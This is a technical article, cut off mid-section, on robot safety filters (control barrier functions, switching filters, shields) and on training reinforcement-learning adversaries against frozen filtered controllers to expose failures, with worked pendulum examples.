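# Adversarial reinforcement-learning agents that test controllers behind safety filters

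## Safety filters and the ways they can fail

A safety filter is a runtime process that checks the action a controller proposes and changes that action when it threatens a safety constraint. Engineers place the filter between the task policy, which pursues a goal such as walking a robot to a waypoint, and the motors that carry out commands. The task policy may be a hand-written controller, a neural network or a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, describes a filter that corrects a human racing driver. The task policy and its filter together form the filtered controller, which a safety test has to examine because it is what moves the machine.

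Many safety filters come with a proof that the system will stay safe, but the proof assumes conditions that a real system may not meet. One way to check is to build an adversary, an agent that earns a reward when the filtered controller breaks a constraint. The adversary, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the shoves, rival's moves or road conditions that the controller has to face. The failures it can find depend on where the real system differs from the one assumed in the proof.

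### The control loop and the failure set

At each time step $t$ the system has a state $x_t$ (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities), the controller applies an action $u_t$, and the surroundings add a disturbance $d_t$, such as a gust or an error in the model of the ground. Together they determine the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t).$$

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses this formulation, which requires the designer to fix two sets in advance. The failure set contains the states that must never occur. It is described by a safety margin $g(x)$, such as the signed distance to an obstacle, which is negative exactly when $x$ is in the failure set. The disturbance set $\mathcal{D}$ is the bounded set of forces, errors or other inputs against which the filter must keep the system safe.

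The smaller of their two test systems is an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps it up. Let $\theta$ be its angle from upright, in radians, and $\omega$ the rate at which the angle changes. Then

$$\dot\omega = 10\sin\theta + \tfrac12\,\big(u + F\cos\theta\big),$$

where the control input obeys $|u| \le 20$ and the disturbing force obeys $|F| \le 2$. Failure means $|\theta| > \pi/3$, a lean of more than 60 degrees, so $\pi/3 - |\theta|$ can serve as the safety margin. These numbers leave the controller little to spare at the edge. At 60 degrees gravity contributes 8.66 radians per second squared to the fall, the strongest push adds 0.5, and full control takes away 10. That leaves 0.84 for braking.

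A positive margin therefore does not guarantee safety. For example, a pendulum at 50 degrees has a margin of 10 degrees before it fails at 60. Integrating the equations shows that, with no disturbance, full control stops it before 60 degrees if it is moving outward at less than about 0.80 radians per second. Under the worst push, that maximum speed drops to about 0.66. At 1 radian per second, the pendulum has not failed yet, but no control input within the bound can prevent failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

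What matters, then, is the set of states from which some control policy can avoid failure for ever, whatever disturbances from $\mathcal{D}$ arrive. Oh and colleagues call it the maximal robust safe set, and they characterise it by a safety value function $V$ that solves the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

$V(x)$ is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee for all time against the worst disturbances. The order of the maximum and the minimum means that the disturbance at each step can depend on the action just chosen. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ make up the safe set. For a pendulum, this set includes passing through upright at speeds up to about 3.0 radians per second. The pendulum has only two state variables, so a computer can solve the equation on a grid. A grid is infeasible for the paper's other test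 system, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, so the paper uses learning instead.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, by trial and error. An agent follows its current policy through an episode, which runs from a starting state until, for example, a fall or a time limit. After each action it receives a number, the reward $r_t$. It adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms train two neural networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows a given action in a given state. Training then shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates.

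Both sides of a safety test use the technique. An adversary is also a policy, but its actions are disturbances and its reward rises when the system fails. A safety critic estimates the worst future margin, the quantity $V$ above, instead of a sum of rewards.

### Three filters

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, divides a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed command and an intervention that replaces an unsafe one. The three main designs differ in both parts.

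A control barrier function (CBF) is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every failure state, and the filter keeps the system inside the region $h(x) \ge 0$ by limiting how fast $h$ may fall. At each step it looks for the permitted action closest to the task policy's proposal $u^{\text{task}}$:

$$u(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u^{\text{task}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{d\in\mathcal{D}} h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ \ge\ \beta\big(h(x)\big).$$

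Here $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$. If $\beta(r) = 0.9\,r$, for example, $h$ can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so the filter lets the system approach the boundary of the region but slows it down as it gets closer. In continuous time, the constraint is $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is also increasing and $\alpha(0)=0$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) made this approach practical by combining the barrier condition and the performance objective in one quadratic program that the controller solves in real time. This works because the constraint is linear in $u$ for many mechanical systems.

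The hard part is finding $h$. For the pendulum, Oh and colleagues derive a valid barrier by hand:

$$h(\theta,\omega) = \cos\theta - \frac12 - \frac{\sqrt3}{2\,(19-10\sqrt3)}\,\omega^2.$$

The constant $19 - 10\sqrt3$, about 1.68, is twice the 0.84 of braking left at the failure angle. The barrier in effect uses this weakest braking value everywhere, which makes it safe but overly conservative, since the pendulum brakes far better near upright. At upright, it admits speeds only up to 0.98 radians per second, a third of what the maximal set allows. The second hand-made barrier, $1 - 16\theta^2 - 8\theta\omega - 4\omega^2$, comes from earlier work that put no bound on the control. Its guarantee does not carry over once $|u| \le 20$ applies, so it serves only as a heuristic baseline.

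The switching filter makes no attempt to find a close substitute. It lets the task policy's action through as long as the next state stays in the safe set under every disturbance, and otherwise hands control to a fallback policy $\pi^{\text{fb}}$, a controller that seeks only safety:

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} u^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_{d\in\mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u^{\text{task}},d)\big) \ge 0,\\[2pt] \pi^{\text{fb}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

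*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses the same scheme without the disturbance. This filter interferes as rarely as a safe filter can, but as a result it intervenes at the last moment and with full force. Oh and colleagues observed their robot chattering between the two controllers.

A shield comes from a different tradition, that of formal verification, and works on a discrete model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) translate the safety specification into a finite automaton, and do the same with a coarse abstraction of how the environment can respond. The product of the two automata is a game in which the environment picks the next observation $l$ and the controller picks the next action $a$. Solving the game yields the winning region $W$, the game states $s$ from which the controller can avoid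 a violation for ever. With $\delta(s,l,a)$ for the game state that follows, the shield is

$$\text{shield}(s,l,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(s,l,a) \in W,\\ a' & \text{otherwise, for a fixed } a' \text{ with } \delta(s,l,a') \in W.\end{cases}$$

The example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is at most 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could then fill the tank. Nobody wrote this rule by hand; it follows from the specification and the abstraction.

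Newer shields work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield passes every action whose risk stays at or below a threshold and replaces the others. In some states no action meets the threshold. A shield that restricts the choice beforehand then offers the least risky actions available, which is sensible, though it is no longer a guarantee. The user must also supply the discrete model, and Pranger and Könighofer count the effort of building one among the main reasons why so few practitioners use shields.

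### What an exact filter leaves to an adversary

Suppose an adversary receives a reward of 1 when the system enters the failure set and 0 at every other step. Suppose also that the filter is exact, meaning that its barrier satisfies the condition above for the true dynamics and the machine carries out the action the filter computes. If the system starts inside the safe region and every disturbance the adversary picks lies in $\mathcal{D}$, then the adversary's reward is zero in every episode, whatever its policy.

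The proof is by induction. If $h(x_t) \ge 0$, the barrier condition guarantees that at least one permitted action exists. The filter applies a permitted action, so the next state satisfies $h(x_{t+1}) \ge \beta(h(x_t)) \ge 0$ for every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$. The system therefore remains in the region, and the same argument applies at every later step. The region contains no failure states, so no violation occurs. Oh and colleagues prove this for $h = V$, which extends the guarantee to the whole maximal robust safe set, for any $\beta$ with $\beta(r) \le r$.

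The same result holds for the switching filter. It passes a task action only if every disturbance leads to $V \ge 0$, and when it rejects one, the best fallback action also keeps $V \ge 0$, by the definition of $V$. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for shields, showing that a run can reach an error state of the specification only after the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. A probabilistic shield with a threshold above zero gives a weaker guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a slippery path beside lava with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and both shields allowed a small number of violations, as such thresholds permit.

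If the filter is exact, an adversary that stays inside $\mathcal{D}$ cannot force a violation from a safe starting state, even with longer training, a larger network or a better algorithm. A violation under these limits therefore proves that the filter is not exact. A violation under a force larger than the bound, or from a state where no controller could guarantee safety, does not prove this.

### Where the room for failure comes from

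Exactness is hard to achieve. According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs correct optimisation, fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, available corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Learned filters add further difficulties.

**Errors in a learned barrier or critic.** For the four-legged robot, Oh and colleagues replace the exact value function with a safety critic $Q(x,u,d)$, a network that estimates the smallest margin from now on if the controller plays $u$ and the disturbance is $d$. Training pulls the estimate towards the target

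$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma\,\min\{\,g(x'),\,Q(x',u',d')\,\},$$

in which primes mark the next step. A controller actor learns to raise $Q$ and a disturbance actor learns to lower it. Any network has fitting errors, above all in states that training seldom reached, but two features of the method push the error in a particular direction. With $\gamma$ below 1 the target gives extra weight to the current margin, and hence errs towards optimism about failures that lie far ahead. And at runtime the filter cannot search all of $\mathcal{D}$ for the worst disturbance, so it takes the disturbance actor's single proposal in its place. A minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one of its members. Whenever the proposal is not the true worst case, the filter overrates the safety of the action. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to the learned one,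 and they acknowledge that the theorems about the exact solution do not transfer directly to the network. An adversary that finds a different kind of push, far from the one the actor learned, has room to work in.

Filters that work from camera images often use a value function trained on trajectories generated by a learned world model, which adds another layer of approximation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the world model propagate into the value function, and that the filter has no independent check on them.

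A safety filter can fail when its model is wrong. For example, a barrier that is valid for the model's equations may fail on a floor with less grip than the model assumes. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a learned filter that assumes a friction coefficient of 1.0, using 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second. When the true friction was 0.85, the planner was unsafe on 3 layouts without the filter and on none with it. At 0.70, it was unsafe on 7 without the filter and on 1 with it. The filter compensated for most of the friction error, but sixteen layouts are few (the difference at 0.70 has a p-value of 0.07), and two fixed friction values are a much milder test than an adversary free to choose the worst value.

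Shields have the same weakness in their transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested shields built from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, in two variants each of three simulated environments. Shields based on point estimates of the probabilities frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields designed for the worst case within an interval around each estimate met it. The evaluation measured probabilities only coarsely, with fifteen episodes per configuration, averaged over three random seeds. The direction of the result is still statistically unsurprising, because a point estimate is as likely to understate a danger as to overstate it.

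**Delay and discretisation.** *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes how a filter checks the barrier condition at the present state, although its command takes effect slightly later, at a different state. Even a short delay can take the pendulum out of the safe set. When it passes upright at 3.0 radians per second, it is just inside the set. If braking is delayed by 20 milliseconds, with no control in the meantime, the pendulum moves 3.4 degrees, to an angle where the limit is 2.86 radians per second. Kiss and colleagues instead evaluate the condition at a predicted state and treat any prediction error, such as error from an uncertain delay, as a bounded disturbance. The safety guarantee then holds as long as the error stays within that bound.

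Sampling has a similar effect. A digital controller computes an action, holds it for a period $T$, and computes the next. In the meantime the state moves on while the action still fits the old one, and *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that this error can cost the controller its safety property. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, work out what it takes to restore it. Meeting the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ at the sampling instants alone is not sufficient. The controller has to meet a stricter one,

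$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha(h) + \nu(T),$$

and a simple choice of the extra term is $\nu = l\,T\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ bounds how fast the state can move and $l$ bounds how sharply the condition changes with the state. A finer argument from the second derivative of $h$ gets by with half of that or less. Either way the system may have to stay out of a strip along the edge of its safe region, and a longer period calls for a wider strip. A designer who leaves the term out keeps the strip and loses the proof.

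**No feasible action.** The closest-action problem may have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, trace this to conflicts between safety constraints and actuator limits. Kiss and colleagues add that two constraints that can each be satisfied alone can be impossible to satisfy together, as when keeping a distance requires hard braking but another constraint limits braking.

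### Too slow or impossible: the escape-rate dilemma

A less obvious failure than infeasibility occurs when a correction satisfies the filter's condition but acts too slowly to prevent the collision. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the two failures together for humanoid robots in *Not an Accident*. They measure danger with a safety index $\phi$, which is positive when the system is unsafe, the opposite of the sign convention for $h$. When the index is too high, the filter requires it to fall at a minimum speed $R$, called the escape rate, so $\dot\phi \le -R$.

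Whether the robot can comply depends on its control authority. Write the change of the index as $\dot\phi = p(x) + q(x)^{\top}u$, where $p$ is the drift without any control and $q$ is the sensitivity to each control input. If input $j$ can reach at most $\bar u_j$ in either direction, the largest reduction that control can produce is

$$C(x) = \max_{u}\big(-q(x)^{\top}u\big) = \sum_j \bar u_j\,|q_j(x)|,$$

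and an action that meets the demand exists if and only if

$$C(x) \ \ge\ R + p(x).$$

This condition does not depend on the task policy's proposal. The proposal influences which feasible action the filter selects, but a better proposal cannot make an action feasible if none is. When there are several constraints, each must meet the condition, and a single action must also satisfy all of them at once.

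It seems natural to choose a modest $R$ and be done with it. The trouble is what the index contains. For a robot that controls accelerations, the index has to include speed as well as distance, for instance

$$\phi = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the clearance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the required separation and $k$ a positive constant. The demand $\dot\phi \le -R$ then amounts to $\dot d + k\,\ddot d \ge R$, and this does not require $\dot d$ to be positive. The clearance may go on shrinking while the index falls exactly as ordered. If the filter obtains the rate $R$ and no more, the clearance follows

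$$d(t) = A + Rt + \big(d(0) - A\big)e^{-t/k}, \qquad A = d_{\min} - \phi(0) - kR.$$

Bao and colleagues show that if the index already exceeds $d_{\min}$ when the filter engages, a sufficiently small $R$ lets $d$ pass through zero. For an index with a single speed term, as here, the formula also shows that the clearance stays positive if the filter engages before that point and achieves its rate.

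To illustrate the dilemma with the pendulum, let $d = \pi/3 - \theta$ be the clearance to the failure angle, with $k = 0.5$ seconds and $d_{\min} = 0.1$ radians. Suppose the filter engages late, when the pendulum is 0.25 radians from the failure angle (a lean of 45.7 degrees) and moving outward at 0.8 radians per second. The index is then 0.25.

- With $R = 0.1$ the index declines steadily to 0.19, and after 0.58 seconds the pendulum passes 60 degrees.
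- With $R = 0.2$ it turns back 0.01 radians short of the limit.
- With $R = 0.3$ no action satisfies the constraint. The control authority is 5, and gravity, the present speed and the worst push together use up 4.73 of it, which leaves room for an escape rate of 0.27.

Raising the escape rate therefore fixes the first failure, in which the setting requires too slow a retreat, but raising it slightly further causes the second, in which the setting requires a faster retreat than the motors can deliver. The disturbance narrows the range of rates that avoids both failures. Without the push, the motors could meet a rate of 0.62 in this state.

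Even though the optimisation is infeasible in this state, full braking would still stop the pendulum, since the limit at that angle is 0.85 radians per second. The outcome depends on what the software does when the optimiser finds no solution. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter fall short of the required escape rate with a penalty in the objective. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the resulting escape rate may again be too low.

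Bao and colleagues observed the same sequence on a simulated humanoid reaching past an obstacle. Its filter, the Safe Set Algorithm, requires a constant escape rate once the index is positive. At the original setting, the filter engaged but steered the arm away too slowly for the speed it had picked up, and the arm struck the obstacle. A higher setting prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed during the motion, for example from the wrist to the elbow, and at some steps the nearest part had too little control authority to achieve the required rate. The workable interval was narrow and differs with the task and the obstacle, so one fixed setting is unlikely to suit every state the robot can reach. The harmful states came from an inserted intermediate goal, which a search in simulation can find without reinforcement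 learning.

An exact value function $V$ avoids the dilemma because it accounts for every later step. A state from which the motors could not recover has $V < 0$, and the filter never lets the system enter it. The filters that Bao and colleagues studied optimise one step at a time. Each action may satisfy the current constraint and still move the robot towards a state where the next constraint has no solution, so an adversary can start leading the robot there well before the filter has anything to correct.

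## Training an adversary against a fixed filter

An adversary has to plan to lead a robot into such a state, because the harm comes several steps after the first push. Reinforcement learning suits such problems, but it works best when the learner's environment stays the same, and in a game between a controller and a disturbance, both sides may adapt. A tester removes this difficulty by freezing the task policy and the filter, so that only the adversary learns and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem.

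### The frozen-filter decision problem

Write $\phi$ for the filter. In state $x$ the task policy proposes $\pi^{\text{task}}(x)$ and the filter returns the action that the machine executes,

$$\kappa(x) = \phi\big(x,\ \pi^{\text{task}}(x)\big).$$

Since $\kappa$ does not change during the test, it can go straight into the dynamics:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \kappa(x_t),\ d_t\big).$$

The filtered controller is now part of the simulator, so the disturbance is the only free choice. The adversary's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the learner's action. Here the state is $x_t$, the action is a disturbance $d_t$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and the simulator computes the transition.

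An episode ends when the system enters the failure set or when a time limit runs out, and the critic needs to treat these endings differently. A failure is terminal, so there are no later rewards to estimate. The time limit exists only for the tester's convenience. A critic that treats it as terminal will learn that the states where time ran out are harmless, even if the adversary could still have caused a failure from them.

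The best response to the frozen controller has a value function of its own. Let $W(x)$ be the smallest safety margin that will occur if the adversary attacks as well as possible from $x$:

$$W(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \min_{d\in\mathcal{D}} W\big(f(x,\kappa(x),d)\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the Isaacs equation without the maximum over $u$, because $\kappa$ already determines the control action. $V$ is based on the best control action at every step, and the action from $\kappa$ may be worse, so $W(x) \le V(x)$ everywhere. The tester looks for states with $V(x) \ge 0$ and $W(x) < 0$, from which some controller could stay safe but the adversary can make this one fail.

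Suppose a coding error makes the pendulum's filter command only half the available torque whenever the pendulum leans left. When the pendulum is at rest 30 degrees to the left, gravity accelerates it downward at 5 radians per second squared, the worst push adds 0.87, and half torque subtracts only 5, so the pendulum falls over. Full torque would have held it where it was, so $V$ equals the whole remaining margin of 30 degrees, while $W$ is negative.

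Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, apply this construction to a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, and call it a bespoke ultimate stress test. They train a separate adversary against each of four control schemes, two of which include a safety filter. Because each scheme is fixed, they only have to optimise the adversary's policy, and a standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) is enough. The same push in the same state also always has the same effect, so experience from early in training stays valid throughout.

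*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) presents a related method that holds only the fallback policy fixed and trains an adversary to make it fail with the least total effort. The result measures how robust a state is, and the method uses this measure to build a filter. It does not test the finished filter, because the adversary never encounters the task policy or the switching between the task and fallback policies.

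### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The simulator resets to a starting state $x_0$ from which safety is possible.
2. The adversary observes $x_t$ and picks a disturbance $d_t$. During training it picks at random from a distribution, so that it goes on trying new attacks.
3. The task policy proposes $u^{\text{task}}_t$.
4. The filter checks the proposal and returns $u_t$, which is either the same action or a correction.
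5. The simulator advances to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$.
6. The program computes a reward from the new state, stores the whole transition, and returns to step 2 unless the episode is over.
7. At intervals the learning algorithm draws stored transitions and updates the adversary's critic and actor. Nothing else in the loop changes.

The pendulum example shows why the filter has to be in the training loop. Suppose the pendulum is leaning 50 degrees to the right and moving outward at 0.65 radians per second, with a control period of 20 milliseconds. The adversary pushes outward with full force, and the task policy proposes weak braking, $u = -5$. The switching filter computes that this would take the pendulum out of the safe set, and substitutes full braking, $u = -20$. The speed drops to 0.62. Without the filter it would have risen to 0.77, and the adversary would have learnt that an outward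 push from this state leads straight to a fall. That is false for the filtered controller, so an adversary trained on the task policy alone would begin the test with many wrong predictions of this kind.

The adversary needs only a simulator that returns the next state, not the filter's equations or gradients. Oh and colleagues treat their simulator as a black box in this way. This is convenient because a filter that switches between two policies has no useful gradient at the switch. However, training can take a lot of computing time. The filter of Nguyen and colleagues simulates up to 300 steps ahead before it approves a single action, so one step of the adversary's training may require hundreds of simulated steps.

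### When the controller has memory

All this requires the executed action to depend only on the current state. Randomness is harmless as long as the probabilities depend only on the state, but memory causes problems. For instance, a designer might keep the fallback policy running for half a second after each intervention to prevent chattering. The same posture of the robot can then lead to two different actions, depending on whether the timer is running, and an adversary that observes only the posture has to find one response for both.

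Including the controller's memory in the state fixes this. If the controller computes $u_t = \kappa(x_t, m_t)$ and updates its memory by $m_{t+1} = \eta(x_t, m_t, d_t)$, then the pair $(x_t, m_t)$ satisfies the condition again, and the adversary should observe both.

One of the filters that So and colleagues derive shows what such a memory can look like. It guards against disturbances whose total effort stays below a budget $D$. Let $J(x)$ be the least effort that would drive the fallback policy to failure from $x$, and let $A_t$ be the effort that the disturbance has already spent. The filter keeps

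$$H = J(x) - D + A_t$$

from becoming negative, and the closer $H$ is to zero, the less freedom the task policy has. Take a budget of 5 and a state with $J = 3$. If the disturbance has spent 2 units, $H$ is zero and the filter is at its strictest. If it has spent 4, $H$ is 2 and the filter allows much more, because a disturbance with 1 unit left cannot cause a failure that costs 3. An adversary that observes $x$ but not $A_t$ cannot tell the two cases apart. In their simulations So and colleagues preferred a simpler filter that needs no record of the effort spent, and this one satisfies the original condition.

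If the adversary can't observe the memory, the failures it finds, such as falls in the simulator, are still valid. But its trained policy is no longer a best response and will tend to miss failures that depend on timing, such as those that occur only just after the fallback policy returns control.

### Filters that plan ahead

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues plans ahead by simulating a match before each decision. In the simulation, the task policy chooses the first action and the fallback policy takes over, while a learned disturbance attacks throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within 300 steps (three seconds) without falling, the filter allows the task action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

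The real controller does not change with time, even though the control policy inside the match switches from the task policy to the fallback policy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the outcome of the match depends on its starting state, not on when the robot visits that state. The match takes $x_t$ as input and returns a yes or no, and the filter keeps only that answer. The filter therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, so it can be treated as part of a fixed environment.

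This argument holds only if the controller makes a fresh decision at every step. On their physical robots, Nguyen and colleagues ran the calculation on a separate computer over a wireless link and kept each decision for ten steps to cover the delay. That version of the controller has memory. An adversary trained against it would need to observe which policy is in force, which comes next, and how many steps remain until the change. A planner that starts each optimisation from its previous solution can also have memory if it runs out of time before converging, because its answer then depends on where it started.

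### What the adversary may control

The tester must decide which inputs the adversary may choose, and that decision determines what a failure means. An input is admissible if it falls within the conditions under which the designer claims the system is safe. Nguyen and colleagues refer to these conditions by the industry term "operational design domain" and describe them as a social contract between the operator and the public.

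The commonest choice is a force at every step. In the quadruped test the adversary's action is a vector of six numbers that encodes a push and the point on the torso where it lands. The push may have any direction and a strength of up to 50 newtons, and the ground is always flat. These are the same limits under which the designers trained the filter, so a fall within them counts against it. The disturbance can also enter through the controls. In one simulation by So and colleagues a car drives at constant speed and turns at the rate

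$$\dot\theta = \omega_{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(u + d_{\max}\,d,\ -1,\ 1\big),$$

where $u$ is the steering command and $d$ the disturbance. The clipping keeps the sum within the range of the steering, so even a large disturbance cannot turn the car faster than its own wheels could. If the limit applies to the total effort of an episode instead of to each step, the adversary has to observe how much it has already spent, or it cannot know whether its next push is admissible.

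An adversary can also play an opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes two robots in a touchdown game, with 62 observed quantities and 12 action dimensions, in which a worst-case opponent learns to make the other robot fail (here as part of building the filter). An opponent's move is admissible if its body can perform the move and the rules of the encounter allow it. Physical limits alone may allow the opponent too much. So and colleagues simulate a robot that crosses a crowd of five agents, each moving at 0.9 metres per second, while the robot's top speed is 0.6. In open space, an agent free to chase the robot would catch it regardless of the filter. They allow the adversary only a brief push on an agent's motion, once that agent has come within the robot's sensing range. A tester also has to decide whether the opponent may wreck itself in the attempt. A real rival would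 seldom do this, but a trained adversary will if nothing in its reward discourages it.

Some conditions stay constant through an episode, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of a load or the lag of a motor. An adversary that controls these makes a single choice $p$ from an admissible range $P$ before the episode starts, and then waits for the result. Learning theory calls this a bandit problem:

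$$\max_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(p)\big],$$

where $R(p)$ is the reward for the whole episode. There are no later states to plan for, so the difficulty of working out which of many pushes caused the fall disappears. The adversary gets only one piece of information from each episode, however, and a step-by-step adversary gets hundreds.

So and colleagues vary one such parameter, though by hand and not with a learned adversary. Six simulated robots have to exchange places without colliding while their motors respond late:

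$$a^{\text{exec}}_{t+1} = \lambda\,a^{\text{exec}}_t + (1-\lambda)\,a^{\text{cmd}}_t, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}.$$

Here $a^{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded acceleration, $a^{\text{exec}}$ the executed one, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\tau$ the lag, which was zero during training. If $\tau$ equals one time step, 37 per cent of the previous acceleration carries over into the next. The paper's own filter kept the best balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goals as the lag grew. A filter trained against bounded disturbances did about as well at moderate lags but deteriorated sharply at longer ones. A sweep by hand is sensible for one parameter. Sweeping ten parameters with ten values each would take ten billion episodes, so a search that learns from earlier trials becomes worthwhile.

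The adversary may also choose the commands that the system receives, such as goals or waypoints, without changing the surroundings. The task policy is then $\pi^{\text{task}}(x, c)$ with a command $c$, and any command that a user could legitimately issue is admissible. Bao and colleagues attacked a humanoid's reaching task this way by inserting an intermediate goal. This is an especially clean test because an exact filter's guarantee holds whatever the task policy proposes, so a failure that requires only unusual commands cannot be blamed on too strong a disturbance.

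Finally, an adversary can alter the controller's observations without changing how the physical state evolves. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts such an attack as admissible if it changes each observed quantity by no more than a fixed bound.

### Choosing after the filter has acted

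In the training loop above, the adversary picks its disturbance before the filter returns an action. If step 2 comes after step 4, the adversary can react to the executed action, and its policy becomes $d_t = \pi^d(x_t, u_t)$. Oh and colleagues build their disturbance actor this way and describe it as a stronger, more targeted adversary. Nguyen and colleagues give their disturbance networks only the state.

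Moving second is an advantage that the Isaacs equation already grants the disturbance, so an exact filter's guarantee still covers it.

Wind cannreact to motor commands as an adversary can, but this matters little for the realism of the failures found if the system is deterministic. The tester can record the pushes that caused a fall and replay them from the same starting state, and the robot will fall again even though the recording reacts to nothing. If the controller acts at random, the adversary's ability to react can change the result. Suppose a robot dodges left or right with equal probability, and a push topples it only if it comes from the side to which the robot is moving. An adversary that sees the dodge succeeds every time, while one that sees only the state succeeds half the time, and wind would do no better. The measured failure rate then depends largely on what the adversary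 can see, and may overstate the risk from wind.

The advantage of observing $u_t$ is smaller still against a single frozen, deterministic controller. The executed action is $\kappa(x_t)$, a function of the state, so an adversary with enough training could learn to predict it. The best attack is therefore equally damaging with or without $u_t$. Supplying $u_t$ only saves the network from learning to imitate the controller, though this may still help considerably when the controller is a switching filter with a complicated boundary.

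The extra input matters more when one adversary has to face many controllers. Oh and colleagues found their first disturbance policy unsuitable for this because they had trained it together with one safety-seeking controller, and it was a worst-case response to that controller's actions. A filter that looks for the closest safe substitute picks other actions, against which the disturbance policy might push only weakly. They therefore trained a second disturbance policy on states and actions from a varied collection of controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retrained their disturbance policy for the same reason in *Winning a Won Game*, a later paper on quadruped jumping and simulated car racing.

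Such an all-purpose adversary is still not a best response to any particular filter. It minimises a critic that predicts later steps as if the controller from training were still acting, and the filter under test may act differently in those steps. The quadruped experiment of Oh and colleagues has a further weakness, because its adversary was the same disturbance policy that their filter uses at runtime to predict the worst push. The filter's prediction was therefore right at every step, which would not have been the case with an adversary trained against that filter.

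### Disturbances from reachability analysis

For a small enough system there is no need to learn an adversary. Reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that solves the Isaacs equation and its continuous-time relatives on a grid, yields the worst disturbance along with the value function. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, use it to produce opponents for training robust policies, and the same calculation can serve a test. With the sign convention used here, in which a low $V$ means danger, the disturbance is

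$$d^*(x,u) = \arg\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ \nabla V(x)^{\top} f_c(x,u,d),$$

where $f_c$ gives the rate of change of the state. It is the disturbance that lowers the safety value fastest. For the pendulum the force appears only in the equation for the speed, and the formula reduces to

$$F^* = -2\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial \omega}\right).$$

The worst force always has full strength, and the sign of one derivative determines its direction. If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, more speed makes it less safe, so the derivative is negative and the force pushes right.

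Hu and colleagues object that learned adversaries are hard to interpret and may produce implausible disturbances. The objection about interpretability is the stronger one, because one can check why the formula picks a particular disturbance and doesn't have to wonder whether training ran long enough. Implausible disturbances are less of a concern, since scaling a network's output to the admissible range keeps it within the same bounds. Hu and colleagues also report faster convergence and less tuning than with trained adversaries.

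The formula has two drawbacks for testing a filter. One is that its value barely changes where the controller is comfortably in control. Hu and colleagues encountered this in a game between an attacker, who tries to reach a destination, and a defender, who moves one and a half times as fast and tries to catch it. The gradient was almost zero wherever the defender could force a win, so the attacker stopped there. They had to compute a second value function, for a game without a defender, to keep the attacker moving toward its destination.

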